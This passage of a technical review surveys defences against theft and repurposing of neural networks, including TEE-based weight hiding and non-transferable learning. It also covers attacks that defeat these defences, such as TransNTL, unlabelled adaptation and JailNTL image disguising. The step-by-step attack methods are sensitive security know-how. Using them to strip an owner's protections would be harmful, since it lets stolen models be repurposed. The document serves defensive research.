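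In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks on TEESlice did no better than attacks on a fully hidden model. TEESlice added less than a tenth as much computation as the earlier split designs and lost no accuracy.

The part of TEESlice that a thief can copy is a public model, so copying it for use in a new domain gains nothing over comparison (c), fine-tuning a free pre-trained model. The owner doesn't have to make the copy transfer badly, because everything valuable the owner added stays in the TEE. This depends on a suitable public backbone being available. For the specialised tasks where theft would be most profitable, the private slices might have to be much larger.

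*MirageNet* instead proposes ConvShatter, which leaves all the convolution weights outside the TEE in disguised form. In its simplest version, the owner generates a few random filters for each layer, adds them together in secret proportions, and subtracts the result from every real filter. The graphics processor applies the disguised filters, the random ones and some decoys to the input. The TEE stores the proportions and a record of which filters are decoys, so it can add the subtracted part back to the results. It also hides the input with a random mask and removes the mask's effect afterwards. Finally, the owner shuffles the input channels to make the model harder to compare with a public one.

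Zheng and colleagues tested this against a thief who had up to 10% of the training data. They report attack accuracy as a multiple of the accuracy the thief could get from queries alone.

| Protection | Attack accuracy compared with queries alone |
|---|---|
| None | 2.60 times |
| Magnitude | 2.44 times |
| SOTER | 2.25 times |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 times |
| GroupCover | 1.14 times |
| ConvShatter | 0.56 times |

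The figures for Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet broadly agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that such designs leak a lot. GroupCover, which disguises all the weights by mixing them together, does much better. The figure for ConvShatter is too low because, as with ProDiF, it reflects a bad choice of starting point. A thief who does worse with the disguised weights than without them can ignore them and use queries alone, so the true figure can't be below 1.

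ConvShatter may also reveal more than the tests show. If the owner subtracts the same combination from every filter in a layer, the difference between any two filters stays the same. The thief then knows everything about the layer except how its channels were shuffled and one shared grid of numbers. Zheng and colleagues did not test an attack that uses this. Their preprint is also unfinished. Its abstract still contains a note to replace one of the results with the final value, so all its figures need checking.

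### What it costs to hide all the weights

Running the entire model in a TEE hides all its weights from the thief, and so also the features it has learned. The thief can still query the model, but may learn little from each answer. All 24 popular Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked returned only the predicted label.

Speed is the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues say that full protection can make a model up to 50 times slower. Chen and colleagues report an average slowdown of 12.34 times compared with running the same model on an ordinary processor, and 1.72 times for Slalom, which sends the heavy linear calculations outside the TEE. But Zhang and colleagues exclude Slalom from their tests because it does not protect the weights from theft. Among the designs that disguise the weights, Zheng and colleagues report that GroupCover ran at 56% of their baseline system's speed and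 ConvShatter at 71%.

Memory is also a problem, because VGG-11 takes up about 113 megabytes at four bytes per weight and TrustZone has only 3 to 5 available. A phone would therefore have to load the model in pieces. Some graphics processors now have their own TEE, which could remove much of the speed penalty, although Zheng and colleagues say that such designs still have problems with exposed weights and practical deployment.

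All of these methods also assume that the TEE is secure. Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks that infer the TEE's contents from side effects such as timing, and Chen and colleagues warn that such an attack could reveal DeepAttest's secret fingerprint.

The experiments used image classifiers, mostly small convolutional ones. ConvShatter does not yet work on attention layers, which modern language models rely on, and a language model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes even at two bytes per weight. An owner could still adapt the idea behind TEESlice by running a public language model outside the TEE and keeping a small private addition, such as a LoRA adapter, inside it. A thief who copied the part outside the TEE would have only the public model. The owner would still need to test whether the private part could run fast enough inside the TEE.

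## Can a model be trained to fail outside its authorised domain?

A model can be trained to fail outside its authorised domain, at least on small classification tasks and as long as nobody trains the stolen copy further. Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains the network itself to fail on other domains, so unlike the locks, it needs no key, special device or hidden weights. A thief can still use the copy for its original task.

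Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, use the term "applicability authorisation" for controlling which data a model works on, regardless of who runs it. They give the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to prevent its use on teenagers.

### Building the loss

NTL uses two sets of labelled images, one from the source domain and one from an auxiliary domain, which represents whatever the owner wants to block. L_S and L_A are the model's errors on the source and auxiliary sets. Like the usual classification loss, each error is zero when the model gives the right class a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

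The owner could simply minimise L_S − L_A. But L_A has no upper limit, so training could keep lowering the total by making the wrong answers more and more extreme, at the expense of source accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore scale L_A down and cap it:

L = L_S − min(β, α × L_A)

They set α to 0.1 and β to 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has an L_A of about 2.3, so the second term is about 0.23. The term reaches its cap when L_A is 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.005% for the right class. Beyond that point, worse answers on the auxiliary domain don't improve the training objective, so training only improves performance on the source domain.

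Wang and colleagues considered this version too weak. It might only make the classifier head Ω more sensitive to differences between the domains, while the feature extractor Φ represented both much as before. A thief could then repair the head with a few labelled target images. The full loss therefore includes the distance between the two domains' features:

L = L_S − min(β, α × L_A × L_dis), with L_dis = min(β′, α′ × MMD)

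Because L_A is multiplied by L_dis, errors alone do not lower the loss. If the features of the two domains have the same distribution, L_dis is zero and raising L_A has no effect on the loss.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how differently two sets of points are distributed. Write s and s′ for the features of two source images, and a and a′ for those of two auxiliary images. Then

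MMD = mean(e^−‖s−s′‖²) + mean(e^−‖a−a′‖²) − 2 × mean(e^−‖s−a‖²)

Each exponential is 1 when two images have identical features and close to 0 when their features are far apart. Suppose each image has one feature, which is 0 for every source image and 1 for every auxiliary image. The first two means are 1 and the third is 0.37, so the MMD is 1.26. If the feature is instead 3 for every auxiliary image, the third mean is almost 0 and the MMD is nearly 2, its maximum.

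The second cap, β′, probably has little effect. Wang and colleagues set α′ to 0.1 and β′ to 1. A single MMD is at most 2, so α′ × MMD would be at most 0.2 and could never reach the cap. Their experiments combine five versions of the MMD with different widths. If they add these together, the total is at most 10, so α′ × MMD could reach the cap but not exceed it.

### The argument from information theory

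The idea for the loss came from information theory. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much a reveals about b. Let x be an image, z its features, y its label and n the domain it came from. Researchers who want a model to work everywhere try to make I(z; n) small, so that the features reveal little about the domain. NTL does the opposite. Wang and colleagues prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n)

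The features z are computed from the image, so they can't contain more information about its label y and domain n together than about the image itself. The information about label and domain equals I(z; n) + I(z; y | n), so I(z; n) is at most the information about the image minus I(z; y | n). Making the features less informative about the labels in the auxiliary domain therefore raises the upper limit on I(z; n).

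Raising the upper limit on I(z; n) does not guarantee that I(z; n) itself will rise, so the distance term is meant to increase it. Wang and colleagues show that I(z; n) increases as the MMD grows towards its maximum, if the domains have the same number of samples and each domain's features are spread symmetrically around their centre. Their estimates of I(z; n) also rose while they trained a network on MNIST.

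However, training can separate the domains without removing class information from the features. Suppose it adds 3 to one feature of every target image and changes nothing else. The MMD becomes large, and a head trained on source images may misclassify them, but the target digits are still as easy to tell apart as before. The loss does not rule this out, and low accuracy on the target does not show whether it has happened.

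### Known and unknown targets

In target-specified NTL, the owner has labelled data from the domain to be blocked and uses it directly as the auxiliary domain. Source-only NTL is for an owner who doesn't know what the thief will want. It generates substitutes with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones:

1. The owner trains the GAN on source images. The generator receives random numbers and a label, and the discriminator also learns to name the class.
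2. The owner freezes the discriminator and trains the generator to move its images away from the source, up to a set MMD. A classification term keeps the images recognisable as the right class.
3. The owner repeats this with limits from 0.1 to 0.5, freezing different parts of the generator so that the images change in different directions.
4. The generated images serve as the auxiliary domain in the NTL loss.

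Wang and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST, USPS, SVHN, MNIST-M (MNIST digits on varied backgrounds) and SYN-D (computer-generated digits on noisy backgrounds). These are the averages over the five source datasets and the 20 possible transfers between them:

| Training | Accuracy on the source digits | Accuracy on other digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 54.1% |
| NTL, target known | 94.1% | 11.0% |
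| NTL, source only | 94.4% | 13.3% |

Accuracy fell most for models trained on MNIST-M and tested on MNIST. An ordinary MNIST-M model scored 97.0% on MNIST, higher than its 91.3% on MNIST-M, because MNIST has the same digits without the distracting backgrounds. Target-specified NTL cut the MNIST score to 11.7%, while accuracy on MNIST-M fell only to 89.2%. Source-only NTL, which was trained without MNIST images as a blocked domain, cut the MNIST score to 14.7%.

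The generated images did not cover every domain equally well. A SYN-D model with source-only NTL still scored 39.2% on MNIST, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary SYN-D model. In the other 19 transfers, accuracy fell to about 21% or lower.

The results also held on VisDA, in the transfer from computer-generated images to photographs. Accuracy on the photographs fell from 45.2% to 8.9% when the owner knew the target and to 11.3% when the owner did not. Source accuracy fell by one point at most. The choice of α mattered little on digits, but a source-only VisDA model with a different network kept 28.4% accuracy outside its domain when α was 0.01, compared with 14.4% when it was 0.05.

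These tests measure how well the copy works on new data when a thief doesn't adapt it. An ordinary copy averaged only 54.1% on digits, so such a thief had little accuracy to lose. Zhou and colleagues' networks averaged 76.8% when trained from scratch on 5% of the data from three of these datasets, so a thief with a few hundred labels would not use the unadapted copy. All the NTL networks also started from public ImageNet weights, which a thief could download and fine-tune instead.

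### Authorising inputs with a patch

The owner can also restrict a model to inputs that contain a particular mark. Wang and colleagues use a faint pattern across the whole image, made by adding a fixed amount to the red value of each pixel in an even-numbered row or column (three pixels in four). The amount is 20 out of 255 for MNIST, 80 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for VisDA.

For training, the source domain consists of source images with the patch. The auxiliary domain contains the source images without the patch, along with generated images with and without it. The network should then work only if an image comes from the authorised domain and has the patch.

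| Source domain | Own images with the patch | Own images without it | Highest score on another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| SVHN | 88.9% | 9.2% | 12.9% |
| MNIST-M | 90.6% | 25.6% | 42.7% |
| SYN-D | 95.8% | 33.7% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 11.5% | 42.3% |
| VisDA | 93.2% | 20.9% | 22.5% |

Unlike plain NTL, this also stops a thief without the patch from using the copy for its original task. The two scores above 40% come from closely related domains (MNIST and STL10) with the patch added, so an authorised user could still make some unauthorised use of the model.

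The patch is hard to keep secret. Every pixel in a grey MNIST image has equal red, green and blue values, so anyone who sees one authorised image can identify the patch's pattern. Wang and colleagues leave making the patch unique or hard to forge to later work.

### Text without labels

Target-specified NTL needs labels for the data it blocks, which an owner may not have. Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, removed this requirement and applied the idea to text. Their method, UNTL, fine-tunes BERT, a language model with 109 million weights, by minimising

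L = L_S + β × L_D − λ × min(c, MMD)

L_S is the error on labelled source text, and c caps the distance. L_D is the error of a second classifier that predicts a text's domain from its features. Lowering L_D makes the boundary between the domains clearer. The loss contains no error on the target task, so it needs no target labels.

Zeng and Lu tested this on MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The texts come from magazine articles, telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction, and each genre served as a domain. Ordinary models lost little accuracy outside their own genre, averaging 78.3% on it and 75.0% on the others. Models trained with UNTL averaged 77.4% on their own genre and 35.3% on the others, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The original NTL loss, which uses labels from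 the target domain, did about equally well.

Both parts of the distance helped. Without the domain classifier, source accuracy fell to 74.0%. Without the MMD, target accuracy rose to 43.1%.

Zeng and Lu explain the result using Ben-David and colleagues' upper bound on the error, which rises with the distance between the domains. UNTL made the measured distance about ten times as large. A higher bound allows more error but does not guarantee it, so the evidence that UNTL works comes from the experiments.

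Zeng and Lu also noticed that the trained model tends to give every target text the same label. If most target texts had that label, its accuracy would look high even though the model was useless. The image models may do the same. When Wang and colleagues varied α and α′ for the transfer from MNIST to USPS, target accuracy always stayed between 14.2% and 14.5%. A network that labelled nearly every image as the same digit would score about the same.

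UNTL can also include a key that restores access for some customers. One key is a fixed sentence placed before the text, which raised average target accuracy from 36.0% to 69.7%. The other is an adapter, a small module with only 99,000 weights that changes the input before the rest of the network processes it. The adapter raised target accuracy from 36.1% to 74.4%, almost the same as an ordinary model's. The rest of the network must therefore still be able to do the task on target text. Zeng and Lu trained the adapter together with the network, so the experiment does not show whether a thief could build one afterwards.

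### Using style to tighten the boundary

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Barrier*, argue that NTL's distance measure ignores the classes, which can hurt recognition on the authorised domain. They add that it misses outliers because it compares averages over a limited number of samples, so the model may still work too far outside that domain. Their method, CUTI-domain, creates features between the authorised and unauthorised domains and trains the model to fail on those too.

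The method treats a filter's average output over an image, and the spread of that output, as the image's style. Style in this sense reflects things like brightness, texture and background. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread leaves the content, such as the shape of a digit. CUTI-domain takes the features f of a target image and gives them the style of a source image:

f ← f × Conv(σ_S) + Conv(μ_S)

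Here μ_S and σ_S are the average and spread for the source image, and Conv is a small trainable layer. The result keeps the target image's content and label but looks more like the source. In one pass through the data, the loss is the source error minus the error on these mixed features. In the next pass, it is the source error minus the error on ordinary target images. Neither loss includes an MMD term or a cap.

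*Model Barrier* reports that CUTI-domain reduced accuracy on other digit datasets by an average of 55.94 points, compared with 46.48 for NTL. More than half of that difference comes from higher starting accuracy. The NTL figure is from the original NTL paper, where ordinary models averaged 58.4% on the same twelve transfers, while those in *Model Barrier* averaged 64.0%. After protection, the averages were 8.1% for CUTI-domain and 11.9% for NTL. Guessing gives about 10%, so both methods removed almost all the accuracy this test can measure. CUTI-domain has a clearer benefit on the source domain, where it reduced accuracy by 0.13 points, compared with 1.30 for NTL.

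The patch results in *Model Barrier* need more caution, because the scores are high enough that the models could have been tested on images they had seen in training. *Model Barrier* reports 99.1% for SVHN images with the patch, but only 91.2% for an ordinary SVHN model. For CIFAR-10, its own run of NTL scored 97.5%, compared with 85.9% in the original NTL paper.

*Say No to Freeloader* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CUPI-domain, the same group's later version of CUTI-domain. Unlike CUTI-domain, it removes a target image's own style before adding the source style. It also stores running records of each class's features and styles in both domains, and adds loss terms that push the domains' styles further apart. The paper presents tests on Office-Home and DomainNet as evidence that the method keeps working on more complex data.

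### Giving the model a wrong answer to learn

NTL and CUTI-domain both train the model to increase its error outside the authorised domain. Hong and colleagues explain that this can make training unstable, and that methods which teach the model a specific wrong answer converge better. The loss in those methods has a minimum, as in ordinary training.

DSO uses the next label as the wrong answer, so the model learns to call a 3 a 4. When the target domain is unknown, DSO trains the model against the worst case among small changes to the source distribution. But a model can only give the next label reliably if it recognises the right one. If DSO succeeded completely, a thief who noticed the pattern could subtract one from every answer and recover the original accuracy.

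H-NTL avoids such a simple rule by separating content from style. A helper network learns to produce an answer from an image's style alone. The main model learns to copy that answer on target images and to give the true label, which depends on content, on source images. Style should be roughly independent of content, so an answer based on style reveals little about the class. To imitate unknown targets, H-NTL changes the style of source images, for example by blurring or sharpening them, without changing what they show.

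MAP is for an owner who still has the model but no longer has its training data. It generates images with a GAN and pushes the model away from its own predicted labels on target images, so it needs no target labels either.

Other methods try to stop the thief from fine-tuning the model successfully, not just to make the original copy inaccurate.

### Results on harder images

Most of these papers report tests on digits and other easy datasets. Hong and colleagues compared five methods on nine datasets in a common benchmark, NTLBench. They used the same type of network throughout, shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, and tried five settings around each method's original values. The owner knew the target domain in every case. Each cell in this table gives source accuracy, then target accuracy, before any attack.

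| Dataset | Ordinary training | NTL | CUTI-domain | CUPI-domain | H-NTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7% / 56.0% | 95.6% / 12.2% | 97.0% / 9.5% | 96.7% / 8.8% | 97.5% / 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and STL10 | 88.2% / 65.7% | 83.9% / 9.9% | 85.1% / 10.7% | 86.0% / 11.3% | 87.2% / 9.9% |
| VisDA | 86.8% / 37.7% | 82.0% / 10.9% | 85.3% / 8.9% | 84.6% / 8.2% | 86.5% / 8.6% |
| Office-Home | 66.4% / 36.9% | 64.8% / 32.4% | 56.7% / 17.8% | 11.6% / 2.3% | 51.1% / 17.0% |
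| DomainNet | 45.6% / 9.9% | 7.6% / 1.4% | 14.0% / 2.0% | 0.8% / 0.3% | 33.3% / 2.1% |

The fifth method, SOPHON, was designed mainly to resist fine-tuning. The remaining datasets are rotated MNIST digits, two collections of everyday objects (VLCS and PACS) and wildlife photographs from different places (TerraInc).

On the first three datasets in the table, all four methods cut target accuracy to about the level of guessing and reduced source accuracy by less than five points. They did much worse on Office-Home, which has 65 classes, and DomainNet, which has 345. On Office-Home, NTL preserved source accuracy but barely reduced target accuracy. On DomainNet, it cut source accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6%, too low for the owner to use. CUPI-domain made the source model unusable on both datasets, contrary to the claims in its own paper. Hong and colleagues do not isolate the cause, and the small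 images may have made both datasets harder than usual.

Hong and colleagues summarise each result with an overall score, the average of source accuracy and target error. A model that guesses among hundreds of classes scores about 50%, because its source accuracy is near zero and its target error is near 100%. On DomainNet, CUPI-domain scores 50.3%, NTL 53.1%, CUTI-domain 56.0% and H-NTL 65.6%. The ordinary model, which has no protection, scores 67.9%, so by this measure all four methods are worse than no protection.

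This is not visible in an average over all nine datasets. Hong and colleagues find that CUTI-domain has the best overall average, while H-NTL keeps the highest average source accuracy of the five, at 79.0% compared with 83.0% for ordinary training. Some of the same researchers developed H-NTL.

A low target score can also make a method look more effective than it was. On TerraInc, models trained with H-NTL scored 14.6% on the target domain, but ordinary models scored only 14.9%, so there was little transfer to prevent.

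### Which domains should the owner block?

All of these methods need real or synthetic examples of what to block. An owner may know the target domain when enforcing a specific rule, such as keeping a recommendation system from working on teenagers. But a thief chooses a target domain after the owner has finished training, and has no reason to choose one the owner prepared for.

Synthetic domains help only if they resemble the thief's data. *Model Barrier* criticises NTL's generator for moving images only in specified directions, which can miss others. Its own method, CUTI-domain, adds images with randomly chosen styles to cover more of them. In the paper's tests with unknown targets, accuracy on other digit datasets fell by 53.47 points with CUTI-domain and 51.19 with NTL, so the extra styles and the new loss together made only a small difference.

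All the synthetic images described here also keep the owner's classes and mainly change how the images look. They therefore resemble the data of a thief who wants to read the same digits in a different style of handwriting. A thief who wants to read letters has images with different content and must give the model a new head. Tests on digit-to-digit transfer don't show whether the features would fail on letters too.

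If the owner blocks too wide a range of images, the model can also fail for paying customers. Hong and colleagues describe earlier work which found that NTL and CUTI-domain both reduce accuracy on slightly altered source images. A customer who replaces a scanner or camera might therefore produce images that the model handles as unauthorised. Source accuracy is usually measured on test images from the same collection as the training images, so it would not reveal this problem.

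For language models, Hong and colleagues suggest treating harmless requests as the source and harmful ones as the target, so that the model resists harmful fine-tuning. An owner can collect examples of harmful requests in advance more easily than examples of every commercial use a thief might want. But the evidence from text described here comes from BERT, which only had to choose among three labels. Hong and colleagues also say that blocking transfer between types of input, such as text and images, is largely unexplored. They cite findings that training a language model on images can weaken its safety training on text.

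## Does that training hold when the thief trains the model further?

The training mostly does not hold. In tests on small photographs, the best attacks on models protected by CUTI-domain, H-NTL and CUPI-domain raised target accuracy from about 10% to between 60% and 64%. An unprotected model scored 65.7% without further training. The original NTL method was somewhat more resistant, with the best attack reaching 52.8%. Many other attacks on the same models failed, but some of those failures look like faults in the attack.

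When Wang and colleagues introduced NTL, they reported that six methods for removing watermarks had failed against it. They also wrote that they believed source-free domain adaptation would be ineffective, but they did not present this as a test result.

For the first claim, they trained networks to classify ordinary images correctly but misclassify the same images when a faint patch was added. This failure served as a mark by which an owner could recognise a copy. The six attacks included fine-tuning, pruning (deleting small weights) and overwriting the mark with a new one. After every attack, accuracy on patched images stayed between 9.1% and 16.3%, while networks with ordinary training scored at least 81.7%.

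That result has little bearing on repurposing, because the blocked domain was the owner's own images with a patch, and the attacks were designed to erase a mark, not to make the model work on a new dataset. Later papers rarely tested that second kind of attack. Hong and colleagues list eleven papers on restricting transfer. Four tested attacks with source data, three tested fine-tuning on labelled target data, and none tested both. Nobody had studied attacks with unlabelled target data.

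Hong and colleagues' benchmark, NTLBench, covers all three situations with 15 attacks. They ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL10, using VGG-13, a convolutional network. The thief had 10% of the training images from one domain and trained for up to 50 passes.

### Training on the owner's kind of data

Ordinary fine-tuning does little to raise target accuracy when a thief has source data but no target data. When Hong and colleagues tried all four standard fine-tuning strategies, target accuracy stayed between 9.8% and 11.4% for NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain, and reached at most 16.2% for H-NTL. The models already classified source images well, so further training on those images did little to change how they classified others.

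Hong, Shen and Liu (2024) noticed that protected models fail on far more than the domain the owner chose to block. Their TransNTL attack, presented in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, used the same data and raised target accuracy to 44.3% for NTL, 61.0% for CUTI-domain, 63.7% for H-NTL and 60.6% for CUPI-domain. Source accuracy fell by only one to four points.

In one experiment, the owner permitted MNIST and blocked MNIST-M. The researchers then added random noise to MNIST images. At a moderate noise level, an ordinary model still scored 95.6%, but the NTL model scored 66.1% and the CUTI-domain model 9.1%. The protected models also failed on the house numbers in SVHN, which the owner had not tried to block, scoring 12.3% and 10.0% compared with 37.9% for the ordinary model.

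A protected model gives every target image the same label with high confidence. Hong, Shen and Liu found that slightly noisy CIFAR-10 images pushed protected models towards that same label, and that the models became more confident as the noise increased. An ordinary model becomes less confident with more noise and keeps giving varied answers. A thief without any target images can therefore add noise to source images and use those instead.

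Hong, Shen and Liu traced the problem to how the two behaviours respond to changes in the weights. The network stayed accurate on source images only when its weights were almost exactly right, but it kept failing on target images over a much wider range of weights. In effect, it failed by default and answered correctly only on images very close to the source. This may also be why ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights only slightly, does not remove the failure.

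TransNTL repairs the damage around the source domain:

1. The thief takes a small set of labelled source images and alters them in several ways, such as adding noise or blurring them.
2. For each batch, the thief finds the alteration that changes the model's answers most.
3. The thief trains the whole network to give the altered images the same answers as the originals, while still classifying the originals correctly.
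4. At every step, the thief calculates the update from weights that have first moved a little in the most harmful direction. This favours solutions that do not depend on exact weights.

The training minimises

max over ε of [ L_clean(θ + ε) + λ × L_match(θ + ε) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and ε is the small harmful change to them. L_clean is the usual error on the original images, L_match is the difference between the answers for original and altered images, and λ sets how much L_match counts. No term refers to the target domain, but the repair spreads to it because the same failure affected images from both domains.

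Matching the answers accounts for most of the gain in target accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 model that used NTL to block STL10, fine-tuning on source images alone left target accuracy at 10.1%. Adding the matching term raised it to 44.8%, and the harmful weight changes in step 4 added another five points.

The next table gives target accuracy before and after TransNTL, with 10% of the source data.

| Source and target | Ordinary model, not adapted | NTL | CUTI-domain |
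|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to other digits | 47.5% | 12.2% to 37.6% | 8.7% to 48.4% |
| SVHN to other digits | 54.7% | 10.6% to 48.2% | 10.9% to 55.3% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL10 | 68.5% | 10.1% to 49.7% | 9.9% to 62.3% |
| STL10 to CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 11.1% to 60.3% | 10.2% to 65.2% |
| VisDA renderings to photographs | 34.0% | 5.5% to 22.5% | 10.3% to 31.2% |

In three of the five cases, the attacked CUTI-domain model did better than a model that was never protected, so TransNTL seems to do more than remove the protection. Training a network to ignore noise and blur can improve its accuracy on new domains, and an unprotected copy would probably improve too if a thief trained it the same way. Hong, Shen and Liu's table does not include that comparison, and without it the attack may appear to have removed more of the protection than it did.

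The paper's abstract reports gains of up to about 72 points. That figure comes from repeating the patch test, where the blocked images are the owner's own. The largest gain on a different dataset was 55.0 points.

The repeated patch test undermines Wang and colleagues' first claim. On VisDA, TransNTL raised an NTL model's accuracy on patched images from 16.3% to 85.3%, close to the 94.0% of an ordinary model. On CIFAR-10 the rise was smaller, from 9.5% to 38.3%. Even RTAL, a fine-tuning method among the six that Wang and colleagues tried, reached 33.4% on VisDA in the new test, compared with 15.7% in theirs.

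Source-only protection, which is for owners who don't know the target domain, was also vulnerable. Hong, Shen and Liu attacked VisDA models that were meant to work only on patched source images. The attack raised accuracy on unauthorised images from 17.1% to 45.8% with NTL and from 20.0% to 47.8% with CUTI-domain, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary model.

### Repairing the weakness before release

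An owner can use the same idea before a thief gets the model. Hong, Shen and Liu added the matching term to CUTI-domain's training so that the model correctly classifies noisy and blurred source images. They call the result R-CUTI.

| Target accuracy | CUTI-domain | R-CUTI |
|---|---|---|
| STL10, before TransNTL | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| STL10, after TransNTL | 62.3% | 10.0% |
| VisDA photographs, before TransNTL | 10.3% | 7.0% |
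| VisDA photographs, after TransNTL | 31.2% | 23.6% |

The repair stopped the attack completely on STL10 but only partly on VisDA, where an ordinary model scores just 34.0%. It lowered source accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 (83.6% instead of 84.3%) and improved it on VisDA. It should also make the model less likely to reject paying customers' images.

R-CUTI trains on the same alterations that TransNTL uses, which is the easiest case for the defence. A thief could try other alterations. The repair also addresses only attacks that start from source data, and NTLBench does not test R-CUTI against attacks that use target images.

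### Training on the thief's own images

Most thieves who want to repurpose a model will have some images from the new domain. The next table shows the target-domain accuracy that Hong and colleagues' main attacks reached on each protected model, with TransNTL included for comparison.

| Attack | NTL | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | CUPI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 10.7% | 9.9% | 11.3% |
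| TransNTL, source data only | 44.3% | 61.0% | 63.7% | 60.6% |
| SHOT, unlabelled target data | 29.6% | 34.7% | 41.9% | 11.3% |
| PLUE, unlabelled target data | 52.8% | 63.8% | 20.1% | 43.6% |
| DIFO, unlabelled target data | 9.2% | 9.2% | 42.1% | 10.4% |
| Labelled target data, head only (better of two) | 10.2% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Labelled target data, whole network, old head | 17.6% | 8.8% | 53.3% | 58.4% |
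| Labelled target data, whole network, new head | 37.8% | 15.9% | 10.4% | 53.1% |

The attacks that use unlabelled data contradict the second claim by Wang and colleagues, who named SHOT among the methods they expected to fail. SHOT roughly tripled the NTL model's accuracy. PLUE, which relies on votes among similar images, did much better and brought the CUTI-domain model to within two percentage points of the 65.7% that an unprotected, unadapted model scores. Three other methods were less successful. One of them, NRC, reached 35.5% on CUTI-domain, but all their other scores were below 20%.

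No attack was best on every model. PLUE was the best unlabelled attack on three of them but reached only 20.1% on H-NTL, where DIFO reached 42.1%. A thief with a small labelled test set can still run all the attacks and keep the best copy.

Training only the head failed on every model, whether or not the thief reset the head first. NTL's loss does not determine whether training removes class information from target features or only moves those features. But a new head stayed at chance even with thousands of labelled images, which suggests that the last layer of features contains very little class information. The earlier layers must still contain a good deal, since TransNTL restored most of the accuracy without using any target images.

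### Failed attacks or working protection?

The labelled results for NTL and CUTI-domain underestimate what a thief with labels could achieve. The best labelled attack tested reached 37.8% on NTL and 15.9% on CUTI-domain, while PLUE reached 52.8% and 63.8% without labels. A thief who has labels could ignore them and run PLUE instead.

Some runs ended at chance on both domains. The CUTI-domain network scored 10.1% on the source and 8.8% on the target after the thief fine-tuned all of it with its old head. DIFO left NTL and CUTI-domain models at 9.2% on both. These scores are more likely a sign that the training itself broke down than of strong protection, though the benchmark does not test this.

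DIFO gives the clearest reason to think so, because it trains the copy largely to match CLIP. A network that fails to learn everyday objects from CLIP has probably stopped learning altogether.

In NTLBench, the thief has between 4,000 and 4,800 labelled images when CIFAR-10 is the target, depending on how the researchers divided the dataset. The network trained from scratch in the DeepSteal experiments reached over 70% accuracy with about that many images, so a thief whose fine-tuned copy scores 8.8% could do far better by resetting all the weights and training from scratch.

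Against H-NTL, fine-tuning the whole network gave 53.3% when the thief kept the old head but 10.4% when the thief reset it. Both runs could change every weight and had the same labelled images, so the lower score probably reflects a poor learning rate or an unlucky start. The VGG-13 used here also lacks batch normalisation, which keeps each layer's outputs within a steady range and makes training less sensitive to such settings. Hong and colleagues tuned each protection method but describe no similar search for the attacks.

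If poor tuning explains the failures, the models are less well protected than the table suggests. Even where an attack succeeded, it is hard to say how much protection remains, because baselines are missing. The 65.7% for an ordinary model is its accuracy before any adaptation. A fair comparison would fine-tune that model with the same labels or adapt it with PLUE, which would probably raise its accuracy. If PLUE raised an ordinary copy to 75%, for example, CUTI-domain would still be lowering the thief's accuracy by about 11 points.

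The attack tables also don't show how well a thief would do by training a model from scratch, and that baseline could differ greatly between the two datasets. Training from scratch on a small set of images did very badly on STL10 in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but much better on CIFAR-10 in the DeepSteal tests. A stolen model that has regained only part of its accuracy might therefore be well worth having on STL10, while a thief with labelled CIFAR-10 images might do better by training from scratch.

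All these attack results come from one type of network and one pair of datasets of everyday photographs, the kind of image for which free models are strongest. The attacks all target image classifiers. UNTL, the text version of NTL, is one of four methods in Hong and colleagues' list that came without a robustness test.

### Disguising the images instead

A thief can also change the images instead of the model. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called JailNTL, which trains a separate network to redraw target images so that they look like source images, then passes the redrawn images to the protected model.

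The thief needs unlabelled target images and a few source images, but not the model's weights. Xiang and colleagues designed the attack for online services that return a score for each class. It would also suit a thief who has copied a model from a phone in a compiled form that doesn't support backpropagation.

The method has to remove the signs of the target domain without changing what the image shows. It combines several kinds of training:

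1. A disguising network f redraws a target image, and a discriminator tries to tell the result from real source images. Training f to fool the discriminator makes its images look more like the source.
2. An inverse network g tries to turn the disguised image back into the original. Training reduces the average difference between g(f(x)) and x, so f can't simply replace a picture of a cat with a convincing picture of a truck.
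3. The same process runs in the other direction, from source to target and back.
4. The thief sends disguised images to the protected model and adjusts f until the answers are as confident, and as varied across the classes, as they are for source images. The thief estimates the adjustments by making small changes and seeing how the scores respond.

Xiang and colleagues compared JailNTL with TransNTL, giving each attack 1% of the source data, or roughly 500 images for CIFAR-10. The table shows target accuracy.

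| Source and target | Protection | No attack | TransNTL | JailNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL10 | NTL | 9.8% | 27.2% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL10 | CUTI-domain | 9.0% | 60.3% | 64.7% |
| STL10 to CIFAR-10 | NTL | 11.0% | 37.7% | 39.8% |
| STL10 to CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 9.9% | 55.9% | 43.5% |
| VisDA renderings to photographs | NTL | 6.7% | 11.1% | 21.7% |
| VisDA renderings to photographs | CUTI-domain | 10.0% | 33.5% | 25.4% |

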